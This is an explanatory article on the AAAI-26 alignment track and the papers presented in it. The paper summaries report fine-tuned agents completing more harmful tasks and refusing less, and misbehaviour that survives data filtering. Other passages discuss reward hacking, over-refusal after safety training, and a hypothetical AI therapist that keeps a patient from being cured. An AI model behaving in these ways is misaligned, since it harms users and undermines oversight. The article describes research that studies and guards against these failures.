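# The AAAI-26 Special Track on AI Alignment (Singapore, January 2026)

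## From a safety track in 2023 to the AAAI-26 call for papers

AAAI-26, the fortieth annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took place in Singapore from 20 to 27 January 2026. It included a Special Track on AI Alignment, which had its own call for papers, chairs and review criteria. AI alignment is research on making the goals and actions of AI systems consistent with human values and intentions. This was the track's second edition. AAAI first ran it at AAAI-25, in Philadelphia in February and March 2025, to replace a special track on safety that had run under two names in 2023 and 2024.

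AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979, when the first A stood for "American". Its conference began in 1980 and covers the whole field, from machine learning and computer vision to planning, robotics and ethics. According to *AAAI 2026*, a page on the conference-tracking site MyHuiban, AAAI accepted 3,032 of 12,957 submissions (23.4%) in 2025. In computer science, a peer-reviewed conference paper is often the final publication, whereas a biologist or an economist would go on to publish in a journal. Giving a subject its own track at a big conference therefore affects researchers' careers as well as the schedule.

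The definition of alignment leaves open whose values count. Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a profile of one of the track's chairs, describes alignment as getting AI systems to act on the goals and values "of their users and of society at large", but users and society can want different things. After a blogger quoted the AAAI-26 call in Language Log's *Alignment* in July 2025, one reader commented that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning, and that talk of aligning the systems is a pretence. The objection has some force as a complaint about the word, but it is less fair to the call, which has room for work on governance and deliberate misuse.

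### Main track, special track and workshop

Most AAAI papers go through the main technical track, where reviewers apply one set of criteria to everything, while special tracks have their own criteria. AAAI-25 and AAAI-26 each had two special tracks, one on alignment and an older one on AI for Social Impact, where reviewers consider how well a technique fits a social problem instead of rewarding technical novelty alone. Under AAAI's *Main Technical Track* call for 2025, papers in all tracks followed the same reviewing schedule. The tracks also share the proceedings. AAAI (2025) published the papers of the Philadelphia conference in 28 issues, and the alignment papers filled one issue of 586 pages.

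AAAI workshops are less formal than the special track. Researchers propose a subject, AAAI provides the room, and the organisers choose the participants. In its rules for the 2027 workshops, AAAI (2026) expects about 25 to 65 people at each and leaves publication to the organisers. Alignment already had a workshop at AAAI-25, where Chaudhri, Deshwal and colleagues list "Alignment, Morality, and Law" among the 49 held. Its successor in Singapore, AIGOV, took five-page papers and let authors opt out of archival publication so that they could present work already published elsewhere. A special-track paper has up to seven pages of technical content and must not have appeared in an archival publication before. It goes through the conference's own review and appears in its proceedings, which is the main difference for researchers who need a publication that counts professionally.

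### Safety as reliability, 2023 and 2024

The first forerunner was the Safe and Robust AI track, new for AAAI-23. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* raised concerns that many algorithms then in use, in fields including medicine and robotics, could not guarantee safety and handled uncertainty poorly. It sought systems robust to "disturbance, failure, and novel circumstances", with some assurance that they would avoid situations from which they could not recover. The nine topics came largely from control engineering and verification. They included safe learning and control, the measurement of uncertainty and risk, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and online verification (checking that it still does so while it runs).

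The organisers had in mind problems like the following. An engineer specifies that a delivery drone must stay inside a corridor ten metres wide. The research question is whether anyone can prove that it will, for every gust up to a given speed, when the drone has a learned controller and noisy sensors. The three chairs, Chuchu Fan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University, worked on related problems.

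A year later the track had become Safe, Robust and Responsible AI. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* kept all nine topics and added three: transparency and explainability, fairness in decision making, and problems specific to generative AI. The last covered hallucination (fluent but false output), toxicity, leaks of private information and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a system will read. The organisers cited the "recent explosion of interest" in generative AI as background. The three original chairs stayed on, and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras joined them. The new material was added without much change to the old. Fairness, for instance, was listed as a topic but had no keyword of its own for authors to select.

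### The first alignment track

The track changed much more for AAAI-25. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* for that year starts from the prospect of "more and more capable AI systems" and the need to keep their goals and actions in line with human values. Five new chairs replaced the five from 2024. The call dropped the headings for formal methods, online verification and the measurement of uncertainty, and added headings for value alignment, oversight, governance, superintelligence and public participation.

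In the 2023 framing of the drone example, somebody has already specified safe behaviour, and the worry is that wind, sensor faults or unfamiliar surroundings will make the drone fall short of it. But a drone could also meet its specification perfectly and still behave badly. If the specification rewards fast deliveries, for example, the drone could learn to drop parcels from a height. The stated objective would then be wrong or incomplete, and a more capable drone will exploit the gap more thoroughly. Alignment research starts from this second kind of failure, which proofs against the written specification cannot catch.

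The new call still covered robustness and interpretability, listed "safety constraints" among its keywords, and mentioned fairness in a phrase about distributing the risks of AI fairly across society. It was evidently adapted from the old call, because its rule on submission limits for AAAI-25 still named the Safe, Robust and Responsible track where it should have named the alignment track.

### The eight topics of the AAAI-26 call

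AAAI (2025) listed eight topics for the Singapore conference, each with one or two broad questions. Some talks in AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), the conference's schedule of alignment talks, give a better idea of what a researcher can work on.

The first topic is **value alignment and reward modelling**, which depends on a technique that much of the track takes for granted. Many AI systems learn by maximising a reward, a number that a reward function assigns to what they do. Brown, in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, calls writing these functions by hand difficult and error-prone even for domain experts. For a chatbot it is close to hopeless, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People are much better at comparing two answers, and a reward model is trained on such human judgements to score an AI system's outputs.

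Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is "about a day"; answer B is "about two weeks". A human rater prefers A. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and the usual way to turn two scores into a predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the untrained model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, it gives the rater's choice, A, a probability of 0.38. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices more probable. Once the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0, the probability is 0.88. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

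In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the chatbot drifts too far from its original version, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and with enough training the chatbot will find answers that score well but that people would dislike.

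Even the rice example shows two difficulties. A rater who wrongly believes that rice keeps for two weeks will choose B, and the reward model will treat this as a preference for bad advice. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that standard methods can treat a person's false belief about how the world works as a preference. The other difficulty is that raters disagree. If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, in favour of short answers, and a system that simply maximises the score gives short answers to everybody. So a concrete question under this heading is how to train on the preferences of both groups without letting the larger one win every time. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz gave a talk in Singapore on RLHF with diverse preferences. The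 wider aim, which researchers call pluralistic alignment, is to align AI to the values of groups that disagree without reducing those values to one average.

**Scalable oversight and control** addresses cases where the rater cannot tell which answer is better. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people find hard to check unaided. For example, a person with no training in a subject might try to find the one false step in a long and plausible solution with help from a second AI system. To test whether this works, researchers need solutions whose errors experts have already marked, which Recchia and colleagues supply in *FindTheFlaws*. Control means keeping a system within set limits, whatever its goals.

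**Robustness and security** is the heading closest to the 2023 track, though attackers are now as prominent in it as natural conditions such as weather. One question under this heading is whether someone can still get a harmful answer from a language model when the developer filters both its input and its output.

Under **interpretability**, the organisers ask for explanations of how models work that suit different audiences. An explanation might identify which part of a speech recogniser's internal computation produced a word that nobody spoke. A doctor dictating notes and an engineer repairing the model would need different explanations of that error.

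**Governance** covers policy and regulation. Wei and Heim's talk is on incident reporting for general-purpose AI, which suggests questions about what a company must report, to whom, and how soon after such a system causes harm.

**Superintelligence** is the most speculative of the eight, though the organisers carefully described it as the control of systems that may surpass people "in some respects". One question is whether a system that can plan better than its operators would still let them correct it or switch it off. This disposition is called corrigibility, and it appears in AAAI's keyword list misspelt as "corribility".

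The **evaluation** heading covers tests of whether alignment techniques work, as well as research on miscalibration and side effects, which Chang and colleagues spoke about at AAAI-26. For example, a model asked to make a paragraph slightly more formal might make it too formal or change its meaning.

**Participation** differs from the first topic in what people get to decide. A rater comparing two answers about rice supplies data for a purpose someone else has chosen. If a health service plans to sort patients with a chatbot, researchers studying participation would ask how those patients could help settle the rules the chatbot follows, and who decides when they disagree.

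### Criteria, rules and dates

Reviewers were to judge each paper on four criteria: whether it addressed a problem central to developing safe AI systems aligned with human values; whether it engaged with existing alignment research; whether it offered a new method, perspective or analysis; and whether its evaluation was good enough to show that the approach helped. AAAI called these criteria "similar but slightly different" from the main track's. In the main track for 2025, reviewers scored significance and novelty, soundness, clarity and relevance to the AAAI community.

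The second criterion is the most restrictive. An author could not expect to do well by adding the word "alignment" to the title of an ordinary paper on image classifiers, at least if reviewers followed their instructions. The third allows conceptual work. The fourth suits experiments better than policy essays, which seldom include an evaluation that could "prove" anything, and the call has no separate standard for governance papers.

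AAAI allowed no transfers between the main track and the alignment track, so authors had to choose before they submitted. A paper on jailbreaks or reward models submitted to the main track stayed there. The alignment track therefore contains only papers whose authors chose it, which limits its use as a gauge of alignment research at AAAI. The track also didn't let anyone submit more papers, because AAAI capped each person at ten submissions across the main track and both special tracks combined.

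Abstracts were due on 25 July 2025 and full papers on 1 August, with code and other supplementary material due three days later. Review was double-blind, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other, and had two phases. According to AAAI (2025), papers with sufficiently negative first reviews were rejected in September, without an opportunity for authors to respond. The rest went to additional reviewers, who could not see the earlier reviews until they had submitted their own. Authors could respond between 7 and 13 October, and final decisions came on 8 November. An early announcement, DMANET's *AAAI-26 Call For Papers* (2025), had listed 3 November for main-track decisions. It also specified that each main-track paper would receive one AI-generated review in the first phase, which would not affect the decision.

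The AAAI-26 call took almost all of its substance from the AAAI-25 call. The eight topics, four criteria and keywords are word for word the same, including the misspelling "corribility". The organisers changed the dates and chairs and corrected the track's name in the submission limit. They kept the opening, in which AAAI "is pleased to announce" the track, which may be why people think 2026 was its first year. The call was not fully rewritten until AAAI-27.

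The general call for AAAI-26 included a new paragraph on the track, which MyHuiban reproduces. Its topics include mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), economic incentives, and international cooperation on shared standards for evaluation. It also lists "safe-by-design engineering", including formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. This is a partial return to the concerns of 2023. The paragraph doesn't mention superintelligence, and it makes the track sound more empirical and more institutional than the track's own page does.

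The stated aim of both editions is to present the problems of alignment as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", meaning work on making systems able to do more. This implies that the organisers thought alignment did not yet have that standing in academic AI. A separate track is an odd way to seek equal standing because it sets alignment apart from other research, but it guarantees reviewers who are looking for alignment work and puts that work in the same proceedings under the same timetable. The wording of a call cannot show whether the track raised anyone's opinion of the subject.

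### The chairs

Five people chaired the track in 2025 and three in 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman, both listed at MIT, served both times, and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University joined them for AAAI-26. The other three 2025 chairs, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montréal, did not return.

Bengio had brought fame and a particular concern about dangerous AI agents. In December 2025, he presented a safety argument for a proposed "Scientist AI" in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025). *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, which summarizes his talk, describes a system whose highly confident statements people could trust to be honest, and that would be unlikely to develop dangerous agency by accident. The Anthropic chairs had given the track a direct link to a company that trains frontier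 models. The change left the track with no industry chairs and only university researchers in charge. Neither call includes a reason for it.

Hadfield-Menell runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, whose research covers learning from human feedback, the internals of AI models and the social structures needed to oversee them. Its 2025 papers include one on managing the risks of models whose weights anyone can download, and another on the unreliability of tests for cultural alignment in language models. Sanneman works on explainable AI to help people and AI systems reach a shared understanding of what the people want. According to a conference biography under *speakers and panelists*, Sanneman was a postdoctoral researcher with Hadfield-Menell and Julie Shah, one of the two program chairs of AAAI-25, and has since moved to Arizona State University.

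Sreedharan's home page, *sarath sreedharan*, lists a core interest in systems that behave as people expect. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) make this idea more precise in *Expectation Alignment*. They observe that researchers constantly discuss misspecified objectives without clearly defining what makes an objective misspecified or what would count as fixing it. Their definition starts from the user's beliefs about the AI agent. A person who writes an objective expects the machine to pursue it in a certain way, and on this account the problem arises when the machine behaves differently. The owner of the parcel-dropping drone, for example, asked for speed but expected the drone to land.

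## Papers on human values, feedback and oversight

AAAI's opening slides for the Singapore conference list no alignment-track paper among the outstanding papers, so there is no award to identify the track's best work. The six papers below cover several of the call's topics, with a preference for results that a reader can follow and test. Each examines an assumption behind the usual training method about the people who supply its feedback.

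### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how much harm follows when a learned reward mixes terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are means to something else. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables (a terminal goal), or may dislike them and eat them for the sake of health (an instrumental goal). An assistant that observes only the choice cannot tell which is true, but in the second case the best help might be a healthier ice cream.

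The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a true reward r, which represents the person's terminal goals. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) is better than another if it earns more reward per step in the long run. Each state also has a value V, which measures how far the rewards from there on will exceed the long-run average if the agent acts optimally. A state can have low reward but high value, such as waiting in the queue outside a good restaurant.

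Conflation, in their terms, means training on a mistaken reward that leans from r towards V. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β)r + βV,

where β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

The central example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent's attempts to leave rarely succeed. When one does, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward but leads straight back to the common state. Suppose an attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100 and the large reward is 103. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 103 − 1 = 102, or 1 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal and earn −1 per step.

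| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Terminal goal | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

The mistaken reward looks almost right, and the terminal goal still has by far the highest reward. But staying at the instrumental goal now yields 4.05 per step, while a full round averages (4.05 + 102.95)/102, or about 1.05. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will therefore stay there, which is the worst it could do by the person's own standard. With these numbers, this happens once β exceeds about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

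They also show how such a reward could arise. People who compare two short stretches of behaviour often judge them by where they lead, but the formula from the rice example, applied to behaviour, assumes that raters judge only what happens within each stretch. If each stretch is a single step and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals V up to a constant, which is complete conflation. Parking would then earn 100 per step and a full round about 2. This can happen even when every belief is correct, whereas the pitfall that Shaheen and colleagues described requires a person with false beliefs.

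The theorems about bad behaviour cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. Their best evidence from a richer setting is an older study of Atari games, in which an agent trained on a learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Their example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short abstentions, because a cured patient would leave, is hypothetical. Judgements about the future also don't always cause bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best policy stays the same if the learned reward measures exactly how an action compares with the best one available, though approximations of that quantity did poorly in their experiments.

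### The cost of reaching agreement

A reward that captured one goal perfectly would still leave open how many goals people and AI systems must agree on. Nayebi (2026) treats this as a communication problem in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, and gave an oral presentation of the work on 25 January 2026.

There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task j has a set of possible states of the world and an objective f_j, which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages and update. With one tolerance for all tasks, they reach "⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement" when, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

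Pr(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects after the last message, ε is the largest gap allowed between the agents' expected scores, and δ limits the chance of a larger gap. For example, two doctors and an AI system might have to judge whether a patient can safely go home. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, their expected scores must lie within 0.05 of each other with a probability above 99%.

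The main lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible protocol needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits.

The Ω means "at least in proportion to". Doubling the number of tasks doubles the bound, doubling the number of agents quadruples it, and reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it. The agents in the proof are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, so better hardware or reasoning cannot lower the bound.

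The result holds "for some objectives and starting beliefs", which makes it a worst case, and human values may have enough structure to make agreement much easier. Growth in proportion to M is also fairly mild. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but that requires M itself to be enormous, for example because nearly every state of the world needs its own objective. The mathematics can't show that this is true of people. The paper's definition of alignment is also narrower than the usual meaning of the word. All the agents score states with the same function and differ in their beliefs about the state, so the definition does not easily cover two people who accept the same facts but want different things. It also requires every pair of agents to agree, though a developer might not care whether two AI systems agree with each other.

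Other results concern D, the number of states in a task. For one class of protocols, in which no message shifts beliefs too abruptly, the bound gains a term proportional to D. Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling can need a number of samples exponential in D when the state that matters is very rare. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly for behaviour that people did not want, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. In one illustration, two agents with very loose tolerances make more calculations than there are atoms in the universe, but that figure comes from an upper bound for a particular protocol, so they may need fewer.

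Nayebi recommends that people agree on a short list of values and concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be dangerous, instead of testing everything evenly. This advice is sensible even for a reader who doubts the premise about M. A companion paper by Nayebi proposes a short list of values for corrigibility.

### Moral judgements that shift within two weeks

Reward learning also assumes that each person has a fixed preference to learn. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons over as much as two weeks. Each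 session repeated six comparisons twice, reshuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Coin tosses would have produced a rate of about 34% to 38%. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. The decision rules that a statistical model inferred from each session also agreed slightly less as more time elapsed (rank correlation −0.12).

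Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. They split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and of their inferred decision rules. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less consistent on both measures than for the 147 who were more consistent on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse than the neural network for every group. Among the less consistent participants, errors generally increased with the number of questions since training.

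Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat. It is harder to decide which answers to respect. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers more trustworthy, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Developers can use existing methods to give recent choices more weight or to tolerate noise, but they cannot tell from the choices alone which is needed. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

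The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and doctors with real patients might be more consistent. Two weeks is also a short time to look for moral change. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who did may not be typical.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Pluralistic alignment addresses the fact that people also disagree with one another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. Suppose 60% of a country thinks adult children should take in a frail parent and 40% thinks a care home is fine. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable, presents both views. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user picks. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked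 many times, gives the first answer about 60% of the time and the second about 40%.

Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that standard training may make models less pluralistic in the third sense. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes RLHF more bluntly, arguing that it aims at average preferences and that calling this democratic hides the legitimate differences that averaging removes. The paper grants that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement.

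Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tried several ways of combining people's ratings of chatbot responses. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts related to gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases.

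Some of the disagreement was associated with demographics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Ali and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as differences in the ratings themselves, which overstates the differences. Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales.

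They then fine-tuned seven language models on different subsets of the ratings. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores about 5 points higher than training on conservatives', and the scores were higher by a similar amount with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The effects were modest, and raters within each group agreed only loosely, so a model trained on liberals' ratings, for example, reflects a mixture of views.

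The method of combining ratings had larger effects.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement carries information that training should preserve. That is less clear from the second row, because averaging also removes disagreement yet did about as well as keeping every rating. The unanimity rule discards most cases, so it may have done worse partly because it left less training data. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings, but the researchers made the coarser scales by merging five-point answers and never asked people to use them.

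Another difficulty is that a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored all the outputs, although two human experts who checked 50 of them agreed with it 85% of the time. Its scores can show that outputs became less toxic by one standard, but not that women, conservatives or Black users would find the new models better, which is what a pluralist would want to know. Ali and colleagues say they studied how ordinary training flattens differences and did not build a pluralistic system. Such systems remain uncommon. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026) finds few papers that try to match a model's outputs to the distribution of values in a population.

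### Checking a model that is usually right

The raters in these studies judged matters on which they could reasonably hold an opinion, whereas scalable oversight has to deal with questions whose correct answers the human judge does not know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants four such questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, talked to a chatbot and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half the participants also read its arguments for both answers, which was meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence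 for what one already believes.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's direct answer, which was right 75% of the time. They caught some of its mistakes, answering correctly on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. Judging by their overall accuracy, though, they must also have rejected about 100 correct answers. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the correction owed little to human judgement because the chatbot itself now supported the right answer.

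Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. It helped when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers found this in an analysis they had not planned. Participants who read both arguments were also worse calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. A possible bonus of £6 made no significant difference.

The second study used long answers from GPT-4 and let participants check them online. GPT-4 also gave one group guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones, and the guidance brought no overall advantage. This suggests that access to a search engine may not keep a human overseer independent.

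An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, had more encouraging results, with people working with a model outperforming both the people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants succeeded by relying on their own answer when they already knew it and deferring to the model when they did not. That works only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

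Both studies used models from 2023, participants who were not trained overseers, and deliberately simple protocols. The results therefore do not rule out more elaborate methods, such as a full debate between two AI systems before a human judge, but those methods should at least do better than simply deferring to the model.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of errors marked by experts, comes from an overlapping team and can be used for such tests. Frontier models of early 2025 already matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets. The collection is therefore too easy to show whether oversight would work with stronger models, but it is still useful for experiments with weaker judges. It also lacks errors written by a system that is trying to hide them, and its creators suggest adding such errors through adversarial training.

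## Papers on model behaviour, safety training and governance

Six of the next seven papers study how models learn and behave, and the other discusses what should happen after a model causes harm. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may score differently, but researchers can run the same tests on them. The track also published many papers on attacks against safeguards.

### Teaching a model to act

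An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers often make one by fine-tuning a chatbot, which means training it further on examples of completed tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes a model less likely to refuse harmful tasks, even when every example is harmless.

They fine-tuned three small open models on web browsing and, separately, on writing code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on code. Each agent then attempted both harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. The web results before and after fine-tuning were:

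| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Every model completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after fine-tuning. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often, although Hahm and colleagues also describe a general fall in refusals. GLM and Qwen had refused almost nothing before fine-tuning, so much of the increase in harmful tasks they completed probably comes from greater competence. On the code tasks, all five models refused less often after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that they became less cautious. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40% to 37%.

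The proposed remedy sets the opening words of a model's reply. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and the opening words strongly influence the rest. Every refusal by the original Llama on the web tasks began with "I cannot". When the researchers made the fine-tuned version start each reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

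They therefore automated the search for a better opening with a method called Prefix Injection Guard (PING). A stronger model proposes five openings, and the agent tries each on a small set of tasks. An opening's score is the share of harmless tasks completed plus the share of harmful tasks refused. The highest-scoring openings serve as examples for the next round, and PING selects the best opening after 20 rounds. PING raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 2 points.

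Even with PING, Llama refused only 36% of the harmful code tasks. PING also leaves the model unchanged, so anyone running an open model can omit the opening. But fine-tuning does not seem to erase the information needed to refuse. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In agents that failed to refuse, the probe still gave high scores to phrases such as "hacking tools".

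Later work suggests that developers cannot prevent such problems just by inspecting the training examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned on data from a model that had been told to act adversarially. The agents misbehaved even when the researchers had removed the harmful actions from the data. A general decline in safety does not explain this misbehaviour, because general safety scores fell by similar amounts in all the fine-tuned models, while their misbehaviour as agents varied clearly.

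*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines a related case, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The models mastered the coding task before they began to misbehave, so stopping the training early preserved the coding skill and avoided the misbehaviour. If agents learn in the same order, early stopping would be a simpler remedy than PING.

### Safety training with a thousand examples

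Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, can be poor at refusing harmful requests. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct this with only 1,000 training examples.

The researchers gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as self-harm or breaches of privacy. They gave each request and the relevant policy to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000, balanced across sources and categories.

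The researchers fine-tuned five models that had already been trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the table, safety is the average share of safe responses to four sets of harmful requests, as classified by another model, Llama Guard. Reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
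| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

Safety rose by 40 points on average. Reasoning fell by an average of 1.1 points, but some individual scores changed more. The 7B model's coding score, for instance, fell from 73.8% to 68.3%, while the 32B model's rose from 83.5% to 90.9%.

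A more serious drawback is over-refusal. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, two of the retrained models responded properly only 69% of the time. Wang and colleagues then added as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. This raised the figure to 78% but lowered safety on the harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. On the two smallest models, the 1,000 examples produced safety scores about 21 points higher than 40,000 examples from an earlier collection. Removing the written reasoning lowered safety scores in three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points, but ordinary chat models did better with the answers alone, so the method may not work for other kinds of model. The safety tests covered only written answers, not actions.

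### Recognising a risk and acting on it

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests how models behave when they operate a phone. It has 250 tasks on simulated Android phones, with 13 apps for purposes such as messaging, social media and banking. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the agent to share a picture over Bluetooth. The picture is harmless in one task and shows credit card details in the other. A good agent shares the harmless picture, but refuses to share the other or asks for consent first. Without the harmless task, an agent too incompetent to share any picture would look safe.

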